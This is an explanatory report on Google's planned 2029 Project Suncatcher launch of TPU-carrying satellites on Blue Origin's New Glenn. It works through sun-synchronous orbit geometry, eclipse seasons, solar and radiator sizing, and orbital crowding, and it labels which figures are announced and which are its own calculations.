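# Google's 2029 Suncatcher launch: rack-scale satellites in sun-synchronous orbit

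## What Google announced and what it left unsaid

Project Suncatcher is a Google research program that aims to run artificial intelligence on solar-powered satellites carrying Google's own AI chips. On 19 November 2026, Google and Blue Origin, the rocket company that Jeff Bezos founded, announced a launch services agreement under which Google will supply the satellites and pay Blue Origin to launch them. They plan to launch several satellites on one New Glenn, Blue Origin's large rocket, in the first quarter of 2029. Each satellite will have roughly the computing capacity of a rack of servers and will fly in near-continuous sunlight, according to The Express Tribune's *Google picks Bezos' Blue Origin to launch AI computing satellites in 2029* (2026), a Reuters report. Blue Origin said the orbit will be sun-synchronous, according to EconoTimes' *Google Selects Blue Origin for 2029 Orbital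 AI Satellite Launch* (2026). A sun-synchronous orbit passes near the poles, and its plane turns once a year, which keeps it at the same angle to the Sun.

That is nearly all the companies have said about the hardware. In *We're partnering with Blue Origin on our first heavy-lift Project Suncatcher launch*, project director Travis Beals (2026) called Suncatcher a "long-term moonshot", Google's usual term for research with a distant and uncertain payoff. Engadget's account, which reached many readers through Slashdot's *Google Signs Deal With Blue Origin* (2026), is a little garbled and says that New Glenn "rockets" will carry "several" chips. Reuters and EconoTimes both describe a single mission with several satellites, and several chips would fall far short of a rack, so their account is the better one.

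A TPU, or Tensor Processing Unit, is a chip that Google designs for training and running AI models. Most of the arithmetic in these models consists of multiplying large grids of numbers, and most of a TPU's circuitry is for that operation. Low Earth orbit is the region up to about 2,000 km above the ground, where a satellite circles the Earth in between an hour and a half and a little over two hours. Satellites in sun-synchronous orbits normally fly there, at several hundred kilometers. A heavy-lift rocket, by the usual convention, can put between 20 and 50 metric tons into low Earth orbit. The Luxembourg Space Agency's directory page *Blue Origin* lists 45 tons for the current version of New Glenn. Reuters described the 2029 launch as the first heavy-lift flight dedicated to Suncatcher. On a dedicated flight, one customer has the whole rocket.

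A rack is a cabinet, typically about two meters tall, in which a data center stacks its servers. "Rack" is the most informative word in the announcement, but it is imprecise, because a rack's computing capacity depends on the equipment in it. A rack of ordinary web servers draws something like ten kilowatts of electricity, while one packed with AI chips can draw a hundred or more. Google's phrase, as Slashdot carries it, was "roughly the capacity of a data center rack". Reuters described this as a rack in a conventional data center, which could suggest the lower figure. But the satellites will carry TPUs, and a rack of TPUs in one of Google's buildings holds dozens of chips, which suggests the higher one. The comparison also covers only computing capacity, not power. A chip from 2028 should do the same work as a chip from 2024 on less electricity, so a satellite could match an older rack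 while drawing much less power. Almost everything about the satellite's size depends on which kind of rack Google meant.

Google and Blue Origin have announced few numbers, so this report labels the source of each figure. "Announced" marks what either company has stated about the 2029 flight. Figures from Google's detailed 2025 design study are attributed to the preprint by name, and describe a cluster of satellites that has not been built and has no launch date. "Calculated here" marks an estimate based on physics, public prices or the known properties of similar hardware, with the inputs shown so that readers can redo the calculation with their own.

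### Why put the computers where the sunlight is

Google's case for orbit starts with solar power. *Exploring a space-based, scalable AI infrastructure system design*, the 2025 Google Research post that introduced the technical work, says a solar panel in the right orbit can be up to eight times as productive as one on Earth. Sunlight above the atmosphere delivers about 1,360 watts per square meter, and a panel that always faces the Sun and never enters shadow receives that all year. For an eightfold advantage, a panel on the ground would have to receive an average of 170 watts per square meter over the year, nights and clouds included (calculated here), which is a fair value for an ordinary site in the middle latitudes. The advantage is smaller at sunnier sites. A well-tilted panel in a sunny desert averages nearer 270 watts per square meter, which reduces the advantage to about five times,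 still a large factor.

Steady light also removes most of the need for storage. SiliconANGLE's *Google to launch satellites equipped with its TPU AI chips in 2027* (2025) reported that such satellites need no batteries, whereas a solar plant on the ground needs backup for nights and bad weather. The difference is large, but the claim that they need no batteries is slightly too strong, since Reuters describes sunlight in the 2029 orbit as "near-continuous" and a satellite in Earth's shadow needs another source of power.

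An older idea is to keep the computers on the ground and beam power down to them, usually as microwaves. But the beam spreads as it travels. A transmitter 10 meters wide, working at a wavelength of 12 centimeters from 600 km up, would spread its beam over a patch of ground about 18 km across (calculated here from the standard formula for the width of a diffracted beam, 2.44 times wavelength times distance divided by the width of the transmitter). The receiver would have to cover most of that patch to catch most of the power. A larger transmitter would narrow the patch but put more mass in orbit. A laser beam stays much narrower, but clouds block it. A satellite at 600 km is also above the horizon of any one place for at most about 13 minutes at a time, so each receiver would be idle for most of the day unless many satellites supplied it in turn. Each conversion, from sunlight to electricity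 to microwaves and back to electricity, also loses some of the energy.

Information is far easier to send down than power. A thousand-word chatbot answer is about 50,000 bits, so a link of one megabit per second, slow for a home connection, could deliver twenty such answers every second (calculated here). The satellite uses its power on board and sends down only the results. Short passes over ground stations limit the transmission of both data and power, but data can be sent through relay satellites. The case for computing in orbit is weaker for work that moves a lot of data, such as processing video or loading a large training set. Google Research listed high-bandwidth communication with the ground among the engineering problems still to solve, along with heat and reliability in orbit.

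Data centers on the ground also face constraints. Reuters mentioned electricity grids, land and cooling, and *Google is taking the data center race off-planet* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) added the backlash from residents and politicians against new data centers. These are reasons to want an alternative, but they do not make orbit cheap. Google's economic claim in 2025 was modest. SiliconANGLE quoted Beals as writing that the cost of launching and operating a data center in space "could become" roughly comparable to the energy cost of an equivalent one on the ground, per kilowatt per year. Energy is only part of the cost of a data center on the ground, and neither side of the comparison includes the chips. Google hoped to reach this rough parity at some later date, and that depended on launch prices falling a long way.

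### From the 2025 preprint to the 2029 flight

Google announced the project on 4 November 2025 in *Meet Project Suncatcher* (2025), a short post that came with a preprint, a paper released before peer review. PPC Land gave the preprint's title as *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design*. Its central example is a cluster of 81 satellites that fly in a formation with a one-kilometer radius and exchange data by laser. Google then planned to launch two prototypes by early 2027 in a "learning mission" with Planet Labs, a company that builds and runs satellites for photographing the Earth. Planet said the two would fly in tandem, with a high-bandwidth link between them. Quartz (2026) still reported a plan for two in May 2026, but only one launched on 1 October 2026, aboard a SpaceX rocket. It is the size of a refrigerator and carries four TPUs, and Quiroz-Gutierrez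 reported that it would run experiments in low Earth orbit for about a year. The test of the link requires a second satellite and is planned for 2027. The New Glenn flight follows in the first quarter of 2029.

It is unclear how the 2029 flight grew out of the Planet mission, and EconoTimes pointed out that Blue Origin's announcement does not connect the two. The public schedule shows only the 2027 link test between a prototype with four chips and a rocket full of satellites with dozens of chips each. The schedule is also tight. If the prototype works for its full year, its last results will arrive around October 2027, some 15 to 17 months before the launch window (calculated here). A link test early in 2027 would leave about two years, and one late in the year not much more than one. Engineers normally have to finalize the design of a large satellite well before launch to leave time for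 building and testing, so although early findings from orbit can still shape the 2029 satellites, late ones probably cannot unless the launch is delayed.

The launch date may well move. Reuters called the first quarter of 2029 a target, and a New Glenn rocket exploded on the pad during an engine test on 28 May 2026, according to Spaceflight Now's *Blue Origin’s New Glenn rocket explodes during prelaunch testing at Cape Canaveral* (2026). Google's plans also extend well beyond 2029. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told Fox News in November 2025 that the company would send up "tiny racks of machines", test them and scale from there, and that in "a decade or so" people would see this as a more normal way to build data centers, as quoted by Quartz. The New Glenn flight would come a little over three years into that period.

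### What neither company has published

Blue Origin disclosed neither the number of satellites nor the value of the deal, EconoTimes reported. Press accounts of the two companies' statements also do not specify the satellites' mass, power, altitude or manufacturer, which generation of TPU they will carry, whether lasers will connect them, or what the chips will compute. Calculation can put limits on some of these details, but others will remain unknown until Google discloses them.

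| Not published | What can narrow it |
|---|---|
| Power of each satellite | The known electricity demand of server racks, as a range |
| Mass of each satellite | The area of solar panel and radiator that this power requires |
| Number of satellites | New Glenn's capacity divided by the estimated mass |
| Altitude | The geometry of sun-synchronous orbits and the need for near-continuous sunlight |
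| Contract value | Public estimates of New Glenn's price |
| TPU generation | Only the launch date, which rules out chips that arrive too late for testing |
| Laser links | No calculation; the 2025 preprint gives the performance they would need |
| Workload | No calculation, though the capacity of the link to the ground limits the choice |
| Builder | No calculation |

The first three rows depend on one another. A satellite that draws *P* kilowatts needs solar panels to collect that power and radiators to shed it as heat, and the size of both grows about in proportion to *P*. If the whole spacecraft weighs *k* kilograms per kilowatt, its mass is *k* × *P*, and a rocket that can lift *M* kilograms to the chosen orbit can carry at most *M* / (*k* × *P*) satellites. A decent estimate of what Google means by a rack would therefore make it much easier to estimate each satellite's mass and the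 number per launch. That number would be only an upper limit, because the satellites may fill the space under the nose cone before they reach the rocket's mass limit, and Google may choose not to fill the rocket.

Even without knowing *P*, we can put an upper limit on the satellites' mass. If "several" satellites means at least three, and New Glenn lifts 45 tons to low Earth orbit, they cannot average more than 15 tons each (calculated here). The real limit is lower, since a rocket carries less to a sun-synchronous orbit than to the easiest low orbit, but it still does not exclude much. The number of satellites also suggests the purpose of the flight. If "several" means three to ten, the rocket will carry the equivalent of three to ten racks, while a large data center has thousands. That is too little computing to justify booking a New Glenn, so Google would be paying for experience with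 satellites of a size that might later be worth building in quantity.

The most important omission, for a comparison with the 2025 preprint, is whether the satellites will have laser links. The preprint's design depends on them because a large AI model runs on many chips that constantly exchange intermediate results. The 81 satellites can share such a job only if the connections between them are nearly as good as the cables in a data center. TMTPost's *谷歌选择蓝色起源“新格伦”火箭执行太空AI计算项目发射任务*, a Chinese news brief on the agreement, describes the Suncatcher program as research into networks of satellites, in nearly the same words Google used in 2025. For the 2029 flight itself, the reports give only the orbit and the capacity of each satellite. If the satellites fly without links, they will be several separate computers. The mission would then be a valuable test of power, cooling and radiation at the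 scale of a rack, but it would not test the preprint's main idea. If they fly close together with links, 2029 would be the first trial of a small cluster. It would be odd for Google to put several satellites into the same orbit and never connect them, and a link test is planned for 2027. Both suggest that the satellites will be linked, but the companies have not confirmed it.

It is unclear who will build the satellites. Planet built the October prototype, but its contract is for research and development and covers two small demonstration satellites, according to de Selding in *Dazzled by the vision of 1000s of satellites for orbital data centers*. Planet bases them on Owl, its new Earth-imaging platform, with longer solar panels. A satellite carrying a rack's worth of TPUs would be much bigger, and no report of the November agreement names Planet as its maker. Google could design the satellites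 itself or turn to a larger manufacturer. The launch companies are possible suppliers, but they are also rivals. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that Blue Origin filed a proposal in March 2026 for its own network of 51,600 satellites, Project Sunrise, and that SpaceX, which launched the October prototype, has filed plans for up to a million data-center satellites. The choice of builder matters because experts cited by Reuters said limited satellite production, along with launch costs and engineering, could keep orbital data centers years away from commercial use.

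On the workload, Reuters reported only that Google wants to examine whether solar energy in orbit can support intensive computing. That description fits test programs as well as it fits a service with customers. The technical demands also depend on whether the satellites answer users' questions or train models. Answering questions requires a dependable link to the ground at all hours, but one satellite can do it alone if the model is small enough to fit on board, and an occasional bit error may spoil a single answer. Training a large model requires little contact with users but heavy traffic between chips, and an undetected error can carry over into everything the model learns afterwards.

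## The sun-synchronous orbit, calculated

Google and Blue Origin have named the type of orbit but not its altitude. This section uses 650 km, the mean altitude of the 81-satellite cluster in the preprint *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues, 2025). Figures below without a source are this report's own calculations, which assume a circular orbit and simplify Earth's shadow to a cylinder.

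### How the equatorial bulge turns an orbit

If the Earth were a perfect sphere, the plane of a satellite's orbit would keep the same orientation toward the stars. But because the Earth travels around the Sun, the angle between that plane and the Sun would change by about a degree a day. An orbit that faced the Sun squarely in March would be nearly edge-on to it by June. To hold the angle, the plane has to turn eastward by 0.9856° a day, or one full turn a year. Thrusters could not keep this up for long, but the Earth's shape turns the plane without using fuel.

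The Earth's spin makes it bulge at the equator, where its radius is about 21 km greater than at the poles. The extra mass there pulls a satellite slightly southward when it is over the northern hemisphere and slightly northward when it is over the southern, and both pulls act to tip the orbit toward the equator. But the orbiting satellite has angular momentum, so its orbit responds as a spinning gyroscope does, by turning sideways instead of tipping. The orbit keeps its tilt and swivels around the Earth's axis, a motion called precession. The orbital plane swivels west if the satellite travels eastward, with the Earth's rotation, and swivels east, as a sun-synchronous orbit requires, if the satellite travels slightly westward.

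The rate of precession for a circular orbit is

rate = −(3/2) × *J*₂ × (*R*/*a*)² × *n* × cos *i*

*J*₂ measures the bulge's effect on gravity and is 0.00108263 for the Earth. *R* is the Earth's equatorial radius, 6,378 km, and *a* is the orbit's radius from the Earth's center, 7,028 km. The inclination *i* is the angle between the orbit and the equator, and values above 90° mean the satellite travels westward. The satellite's angular speed *n* is √(*μ*/*a*³), where *μ*, the strength of the Earth's gravity, is 398,600 km³/s². That gives 0.0010715 radians per second, which is one orbit every 97.7 minutes, or 14.7 orbits a day.

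With these values the formula reduces to −7.09° × cos *i* per day. Setting it equal to 0.9856° gives cos *i* = −0.139, so the inclination must be 98.0°. The orbit passes within 8° of each pole and runs slightly against the Earth's rotation, which reduces the payload the rocket can carry.

An inclination error of a tenth of a degree changes the precession by about 4.5° a year, so after a little more than three years the orbit would be 15° from where it should be. A satellite meant to last five years therefore needs either a precise launch or some propellant for corrections. Earth's equatorial bulge also slowly distorts a formation of satellites, but this effect is much smaller.

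### Sun-synchronous is not the same as sunlit

The formula determines how fast the orbital plane turns, and the operator sets the plane's starting orientation by choosing the time of day of the launch. Engineers describe that orientation by the local time on the ground when the satellite crosses the equator. In a noon-midnight orbit, the satellite crosses at midday on one side of the Earth and at midnight on the other. In a dawn-dusk orbit, it crosses around 6 a.m. and 6 p.m. and follows the line between day and night. Both orbits are sun-synchronous, and at 650 km both have an inclination of 98.0°.

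Whether a sun-synchronous orbit passes through the Earth's shadow depends on its altitude and its solar beta angle, which *Space AI Infrastructure* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) defines as the angle between the direction of the Sun and the orbital plane. At a beta angle of zero, the orbit is edge-on to the Sun and the satellite passes through the middle of the shadow. At 90°, the orbit faces the Sun and the satellite stays well clear of the shadow. The threshold is the angle whose sine is *R*/*a*, where *R* is the Earth's radius and *a* is the orbit's radius. At 650 km it is 65.2°. Above this angle the satellite is in sunlight all the way around, and below it part of every orbit is dark.

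A noon-midnight orbit keeps a beta angle close to zero throughout the year. The shadow then covers 65.2° on each side of the midnight point, or 36% of the orbit, and the satellite spends 35 minutes of every 98 in the dark, about 5,400 times a year. It is in sunlight only 64% of the time, which does not match The Express Tribune's description of sunlight in the 2029 orbit as "near-continuous".

The promise about sunlight therefore points fairly clearly to a dawn-dusk orbit, which Agüera y Arcas and colleagues also specified. In 2025, Google Research called it only the "likely" choice. For the 2029 flight it remains an inference, though a different orbit would be surprising.

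### Three months of eclipses

Even a dawn-dusk orbit has some darkness, because the Earth's axis is tilted. The latitude at which the Sun stands overhead, its declination, moves between 23.4° south in December and 23.4° north in June. The orbit itself leans 8° away from the poles. For a satellite that travels north at dusk, the two tilts combine so that

beta = 90° − |declination + 8°|

In December the beta angle is about 75°, above the 65.2° boundary. In June it falls to 58.6°, and the satellite passes through the edge of the Earth's shadow on every orbit. Eclipses begin in early May, when the Sun's declination reaches 16.9° north, and end about 90 days later, in early August. If the satellite travels north at dawn instead, the eclipse season runs from early November to early February. That season is shorter, about 85 days, because the Earth moves faster along its orbit at that time of year.

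The length of each shadow follows from

cos *φ* = √(1 − (*R*/*a*)²) / cos(beta)

where *φ* is half the arc of the orbit that lies in the dark. At the solstice this gives *φ* = 36.3°, or 20% of the orbit, which is just under 20 minutes. The average over the season is about 16 minutes. Across the whole year, the satellite is in sunlight for about 96% of the time.

The same calculation at other altitudes shows what Google could gain by flying higher (all figures calculated here):

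| Altitude | Inclination | Period | Eclipse season | Longest shadow | Time in sunlight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 km | 97.4° | 94.6 min | 100–106 days | 23 min | 95% |
| 650 km | 98.0° | 97.7 min | 85–90 days | 20 min | 96% |
| 1,000 km | 99.5° | 105.1 min | 54–57 days | 13 min | 98–99% |
| 1,400 km | 101.4° | 113.8 min | none | none | 100% |

Any of these would count as near-continuous sunlight, so the companies' phrase is not enough to determine the altitude. Crossing the equator at the wrong time of day reduces sunlight more than flying a little low does. An orbit at 650 km that crosses the equator at 7 instead of 6 o'clock has an eclipse season of about four months, with shadows of up to 23 minutes.

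One of Google's two options for getting through the dark minutes is to carry batteries. Running one kilowatt of equipment through the longest shadow takes 0.33 kilowatt-hours. The satellite would pass through the shadow about 6,700 times over five years, and batteries that must last that many cycles normally discharge less than half their capacity each time. Assuming a 40% discharge and 150 watt-hours per kilogram for the complete pack, the battery would weigh about 5.5 kg per kilowatt. That weight is manageable, but the satellite also has to recharge the battery during the remaining 78 minutes of the orbit while running the chips. This would require solar panels at least 25% larger than the chips alone need, and the extra area would be of little use in the other nine months of the year.

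The other way is to stop computing in the shadow, with a small battery to run the radio, heaters and controls. Pausing for every eclipse would lose about 4% of the year, or 350 hours. Saving and reloading jobs would lose another 110 hours if it took five minutes per eclipse. In *AI Infrastructure in Space*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe a case from orbit in which heat limits interrupted a model that answered questions about images. They concluded that recovering interrupted work needs to be a central part of the design. Eclipses are easier to plan for, because operators know long in advance when each one will occur.

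Pausing is more awkward for a cluster than for one satellite. Satellites within a kilometer of each other, moving at 7.5 km per second, all enter the shadow within about a third of a second, so none of them can take over work from the others. Another cluster elsewhere on the orbit could take over if the data reached it in time. An experimental flight seems likely to compromise by carrying a moderate battery and running its chips at reduced power for a few weeks around the solstice. Google Research wrote only that the orbit "reduces the need for heavy onboard batteries", which is consistent with either pausing or relying on batteries.

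### Eight times as much sunlight as what?

Google's eightfold figure compares a year's sunlight in orbit with a year's sunlight on a panel at mid-latitude. In their preprint, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues cited the US National Solar Radiation Database for this comparison. A panel at 650 km that always faces the Sun receives 1.361 kW per square meter for 96% of the year, or about 11,450 kWh per square meter. The table compares that total with typical yearly totals on the ground, with ratios calculated for this report.

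| Panel on the ground | Sunlight per square meter per year | Advantage of orbit |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed, cloudy northern site | 1,200 kWh | 9.5 times |
| Fixed, ordinary mid-latitude site | 1,500 kWh | 7.6 times |
| Fixed, sunny desert | 2,400 kWh | 4.8 times |
| Turning to follow the Sun, sunny desert | 3,300 kWh | 3.5 times |

A company building a large solar plant would choose a better site than an ordinary mid-latitude one. Orbit's advantage over the best plants on the ground is less than half its advantage over an ordinary site. Turning panels to follow the Sun helps most in deserts, where nearly all the light comes straight from the Sun, and less under cloud, where light comes from the whole sky.

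Google Research's word "productive" suggests electricity produced rather than sunlight received. Ordinary silicon cells convert a share of sunlight roughly a tenth smaller in space than on the ground, because more of the light there is ultraviolet and infrared, which they use poorly. An eightfold advantage in sunlight therefore becomes about sevenfold in electricity, before accounting for radiation damage to the cells.

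The satellite must also keep its panels turned to the Sun. Panels fixed flat in the plane of the orbit would be simpler to build and would lose only about 5% over the year. But on a satellite northbound at dusk, they would lose 15% at the June solstice, in the same weeks as the longest eclipses, which affects how much panel area a rack-scale satellite needs. In a noon-midnight orbit, the eightfold advantage would shrink to about fivefold even with perfect pointing.

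But even the best desert solar plant produces no power at night. To run a data center around the clock, it would need about 14 hours of battery storage in winter, compared with 20 minutes for the satellite.

### What the orbit costs

The first drawback of a dawn-dusk orbit, as Agüera y Arcas and colleagues acknowledged, is a longer delay in communicating with some places on the ground. The orbit stays over the line between day and night while the Earth turns beneath it, so a town on the equator passes under it twice a day, around sunrise and sunset. If Google filled the whole orbit with evenly spaced satellites, and an antenna needed a satellite to be at least 10° above the horizon, the town would have a direct connection for about four and a half hours a day. At noon, the nearest point of the orbit is about a quarter of the way around the world from the town.

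Other satellites can relay the signal over that distance. The path is about 11,000 km, which light covers in 37 milliseconds, so a question and its answer would spend at least 74 milliseconds in transit. Wang and colleagues propose this arrangement, with ordinary communication satellites carrying traffic to and from data centers in dawn-dusk orbit. For a data center directly overhead at 700 to 1,200 km, they give a minimum round trip of 4.7 to 8.0 milliseconds. From geostationary orbit, where sunlight is also plentiful, it would be about 240 milliseconds. A delay of 74 milliseconds would matter little for a chatbot that takes seconds to write its answer. It is a smaller problem than the relay network, which Google would have to build or rent to offer continuous service. For a test flight, Google could wait for the satellites to pass over a ground station, which happens on nearly every orbit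 if the station is near a pole.

Air drag is small at 650 km. The density there is very roughly 10⁻¹³ kg per cubic meter, though it can rise several times when the Sun is active and the upper atmosphere swells. A satellite with one square meter of frontal area per 100 kg would lose about 2 meters per second of speed a year, and perhaps 10 in active years. Dawn-dusk orbits reduce drag because panels that face the Sun meet the air almost edge-on. Google Research lists drag only as "potentially" one of the main disturbances, after the Earth's uneven gravity.

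The thin air also means that a dead satellite could stay in orbit for decades. In 2022 the US Federal Communications Commission adopted a rule that satellites in low Earth orbit must come down within five years of finishing their work. Lowering one side of the orbit to 50 km to steer a large satellite into an empty stretch of ocean takes a delta-v, the total change in speed that the thrusters must supply, of about 170 meters per second. That is far more than the satellite would need to counter drag during its life.

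The near-polar path also brings more radiation. Over most of the Earth, the magnetic field deflects many of the charged particles from the Sun and deep space, but near the poles the field lines run down toward the ground and the particles can follow them. A sun-synchronous satellite crosses these regions twice on every orbit, about 29 times a day. It also passes through the South Atlantic Anomaly, an area off Brazil where the inner radiation belt comes closest to the surface. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues estimated a dose of about 150 rad (a unit of absorbed radiation) a year behind shielding equivalent to 10 mm of aluminum, or 750 rad over five years. Google's chips tolerated more than that in ground tests. But the dose rises steeply as the orbit moves up into the inner belt, and this is the main argument against flying at 1,400 km to escape the eclipses.

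### Crowding, and room for terawatts

Many satellites that photograph the Earth already fly in sun-synchronous orbits between about 600 and 800 km, because the lighting below them stays constant. Their orbital planes have nearly the same inclination but different local times, so they cross at high latitudes, where traffic is densest. In 2007 China destroyed one of its own weather satellites, and in 2009 an American and a Russian satellite collided. Both events left large amounts of debris a little higher up, and fragments sink slowly through 650 km.

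The computing constellations would add far more. One is Blue Origin's proposed Project Sunrise, a network of 51,600 satellites. According to SpaceNews' *Blue Origin joins the orbital data center race*, they would fly in sun-synchronous orbits from 500 to 1,800 km, in planes 5 to 10 km apart in altitude, with 300 to 1,000 satellites in each. The network would need between 52 and 172 planes. The band has room for about 130 at a spacing of 10 km and 260 at 5 km, so this one proposal could take up much of it. The Suncatcher cluster in the preprint is only about a kilometer tall and could fit between two of Blue Origin's planes if both companies kept to their altitudes.

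A satellite in a dawn-dusk orbit can cross the equator heading north at either dusk or dawn, and both options give the same sunlight over the year. But satellites using the two options travel in opposite directions around nearly the same ring, so at equal altitude they would meet over the equator at almost 15 km per second. A collision would be especially bad in a cluster, where neighboring satellites are only 100 to 200 meters apart. Operators would have to agree on one direction or keep the two streams at different altitudes. Using both would have an advantage, because their eclipse seasons fall half a year apart and one stream could work at full power while the other was in shadow.

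Agüera y Arcas and colleagues wrote that "terawatts of compute capacity" could fit in the dawn-dusk band. They gave no derivation, but it is easy to check whether the band has room for the solar panels. One terawatt is a little under a third of the world's average electricity generation. To estimate the power of SpaceX's Starlink satellites, the preprint assumes that cells convert 22% of sunlight and cover 90% of the panel. On those assumptions, a square meter yields 0.27 kW, so a terawatt needs about 3,700 square kilometers of panel. Seen from the Sun, the ring between 500 and 1,400 km altitude has an area of about 41 million square kilometers, so the panels would cover less than 0.01% of it.

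The preprint is right in that sense, and by a wide margin, but the number of satellites would be a problem. A terawatt would take ten million satellites at 100 kW each, nearly 200 times as many as Blue Origin has proposed. If they flew in clusters of 81, with layers 5 km apart over the same range of altitudes, each ring would have a cluster about every 65 km. A cluster covers that distance in under nine seconds. The clusters might keep that spacing while every satellite worked, but at a failure rate of only 1% a year, 100,000 satellites would fail each year in the most crowded part of the sky. Most of them would stay there for years unless something removed them.

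Li and colleagues are skeptical about orbital data centers. They describe the current proposals as visions that do not prove very large installations are practical, and they list orbital safety, launch cost and heat among the unsolved constraints. The number of satellites the band can hold will depend mostly on how reliable they are and how well rival operators coordinate. As early as 2008, engineers proposed assigning slots in sun-synchronous orbit, but no international body allocates them yet.

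## Power, heat and mass of a satellite that carries one rack

The size of the 2029 satellites depends mostly on their power use, and any estimate of that has to start from the racks Google runs on the ground. Figures below without a named source are this report's own calculations.

### What one of Google's racks draws

Google has published the number of chips in its recent racks but apparently not the racks' power. *TPU Rack Overview* (Makhija, 2025), a Google engineer's conference talk, describes the rack for Ironwood, the seventh-generation TPU, as holding 64 chips on 16 trays of four, but gives no figure in kilowatts. The prototype now in orbit carries as many TPUs as one of these trays. The closest thing to a power figure is a trade-press report from the same conference, *Google Provides Detailed Insight on Next-Gen “Ironwood” TPU Superpod* (Mujtaba, 2025), that a fully loaded rack can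 exceed 100 kW.

The estimates here therefore use, as an illustration, a rack of 64 chips that draws 100 kW. That is about 1.6 kW per chip, including its share of the rack's ordinary processors, networking and power conversion.

The true figure could be well above or below this. Google's newer training chip, TPU 8t, comes only 32 to a rack, based on the totals in ServeTheHome's *Google’s TPUv8s for Training and Inference at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) (9,600 chips in 300 racks). Another new model, TPU 8i Max, fits twice the silicon into the same rack footprint, according to Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units*. In *Evolution of Google’s IT Liquid Cooling*, Padilla and Iyengar (2025) told other engineers to prepare for 1 MW racks. On the other hand, ServeTheHome reported that TPU 8t does about twice as much work per watt as Ironwood, so a satellite could match an Ironwood rack on about 50 kW.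 A range of 50 to 200 kW seems reasonable for 2029, though the figure could turn out much higher.

The satellite's power system must also handle rapid swings in demand. The chips in a training job compute at the same time and then wait for data at the same time, so their power use rises and falls together. *Ironwood* (Jouppi and Lakshmanamurthy, 2025) describes megawatt-scale swings within seconds or milliseconds in large training runs. On the ground, the electricity grid absorbs much of this variation. A satellite's panels deliver nearly constant power, so a battery or a bank of capacitors has to supply the peaks. The energy involved is small (a 50 kW swing lasting one second is 14 watt-hours), but the electronics must handle the sudden surge in current.

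### The solar panels

Under the preprint's assumptions (22% efficiency, with cells covering 90% of the panel), solar panels produce 0.27 kW per square meter, so 100 kW requires about 370 square meters. This is the minimum area, for new panels with no power lost between the cell and the chip.

The panels must produce 127 kW when new if the satellite's own equipment (radios, pumps, steering) takes another 5 kW, conversion and wiring lose 8% of the power, and the cells lose 10% of their output over five years. That requires about 470 square meters of panels, or two wings that are each 6 meters wide and 39 meters long. Running the chips at full power through the eclipse season would increase the area to about 590 square meters, because the panels would also have to recharge the battery.

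Gallium arsenide cells would make the panels smaller but cost more. Gaalema, Indyk and Staley (2026), in *Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels*, list 407 watts per square meter for the ones in the newest arrays on the International Space Station. Those would shrink the panels by about a third, or by about a quarter if gaps between the cells again take up a tenth of the area. They put the cost, very roughly, at $50 to $100 per watt, or $6 million to $13 million per satellite, compared with $10 to $30 per watt for the silicon that they think Starlink uses. Silicon looks more likely for a satellite meant as a step towards mass production.

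### From the chip to the radiator

Nearly all the electricity that enters a chip leaves it as heat. On Earth, Google carries that heat away with water. Pumps push the water through narrow channels in a copper plate pressed against each chip, and a heat exchanger passes the heat to the building's own water supply, as Padilla and Iyengar explain. In orbit there is no building to take it. The satellite can lose heat only by radiating it as infrared light, at a rate given by the Stefan-Boltzmann law:

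heat per square meter = *ε* × *σ* × *T*⁴

Here *ε* is the emissivity, a measure of how well the surface radiates (0.9 for a good coating), *σ* is 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ watts per square meter per kelvin to the fourth power, and *T* is the temperature in kelvins. At 60 °C, or 333 K, one face radiates 0.63 kW per square meter. A panel that radiates from both faces emits 1.26 kW per square meter, so it needs an area of about 80 square meters to radiate 100 kW.

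The panel also absorbs heat from its surroundings, which *Orbital Data Centers* (2026) subtracts from the heat the surface emits. The Earth emits about 240 watts of infrared per square meter. At 650 km, a panel edge-on to the Sun absorbs between 105 and 180 watts of that per square meter, depending on how it faces the ground. The warm back of the solar array could add about 100 more. A white surface directly facing the Sun absorbs about 270 watts of sunlight per square meter even if it reflects 80% of the light. It is therefore natural to mount the radiator behind the solar panels and at right angles to them, so that sunlight hits at most its edge.

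The table gives the panel area needed to radiate 100 kW at several temperatures, first for an ideal panel and then for one that absorbs 250 watts of heat per square meter.

| Radiator temperature | Heat shed from both faces | Ideal area | Area with absorbed heat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 °C | 0.57 kW/m² | 176 m² | 314 m² |
| 20 °C | 0.75 kW/m² | 133 m² | 199 m² |
| 45 °C | 1.05 kW/m² | 96 m² | 126 m² |
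| 60 °C | 1.26 kW/m² | 80 m² | 99 m² |
| 80 °C | 1.59 kW/m² | 63 m² | 75 m² |

A hotter radiator can be smaller, but the chip has to be hotter still, because the temperature drops at every joint between them. Heat passes from the silicon through the chip's package and a thin layer of paste or metal into a metal plate, then travels along pipes to the radiator and spreads across the panel. Gaalema and colleagues put the silicon in Nvidia's Rubin, a chip of similar class, at 85 to 90 °C with coolant at 45 °C, and at 103 to 105 °C with coolant at 60 °C. Nvidia's limit is 105 °C. If a TPU behaves the same way, a 60 °C radiator leaves no margin.

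Heat also shortens a chip's life. ServeTheHome reported from Google's talk that wear roughly doubles with every 10 to 15 °C, so going from 45 to 60 °C would double or nearly triple it. A hotter chip also wastes more electricity through leakage. Gaalema and colleagues extrapolated from Rubin's published operating point and estimated that producing one token, a word or part of a word, takes 0.204 joules with coolant at 35 °C, 0.213 at 45 °C and 0.274 at 60 °C. They caution that only experiments can confirm the values for temperatures other than 45 °C.

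If those numbers are even roughly right, the best temperature for the whole satellite is probably nearer 45 than 60 °C. A job that needs 100 kW at 35 °C requires a radiator of 149 square meters. At 45 °C the same job needs 104 kW and 131 square meters. At 60 °C it needs 134 kW and 133 square meters, so the extra heat cancels the benefit of running the radiator hotter than 45 °C, and the solar panels have to be a third larger than at 35 °C.

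A practical radiator at 45 °C would have to shed about 110 kW, including heat from the satellite's other equipment. Its outer edges would run cooler than its center. If this reduces its cooling capacity by 10%, the radiator needs an area of about 150 square meters. The mass estimate below uses this figure.

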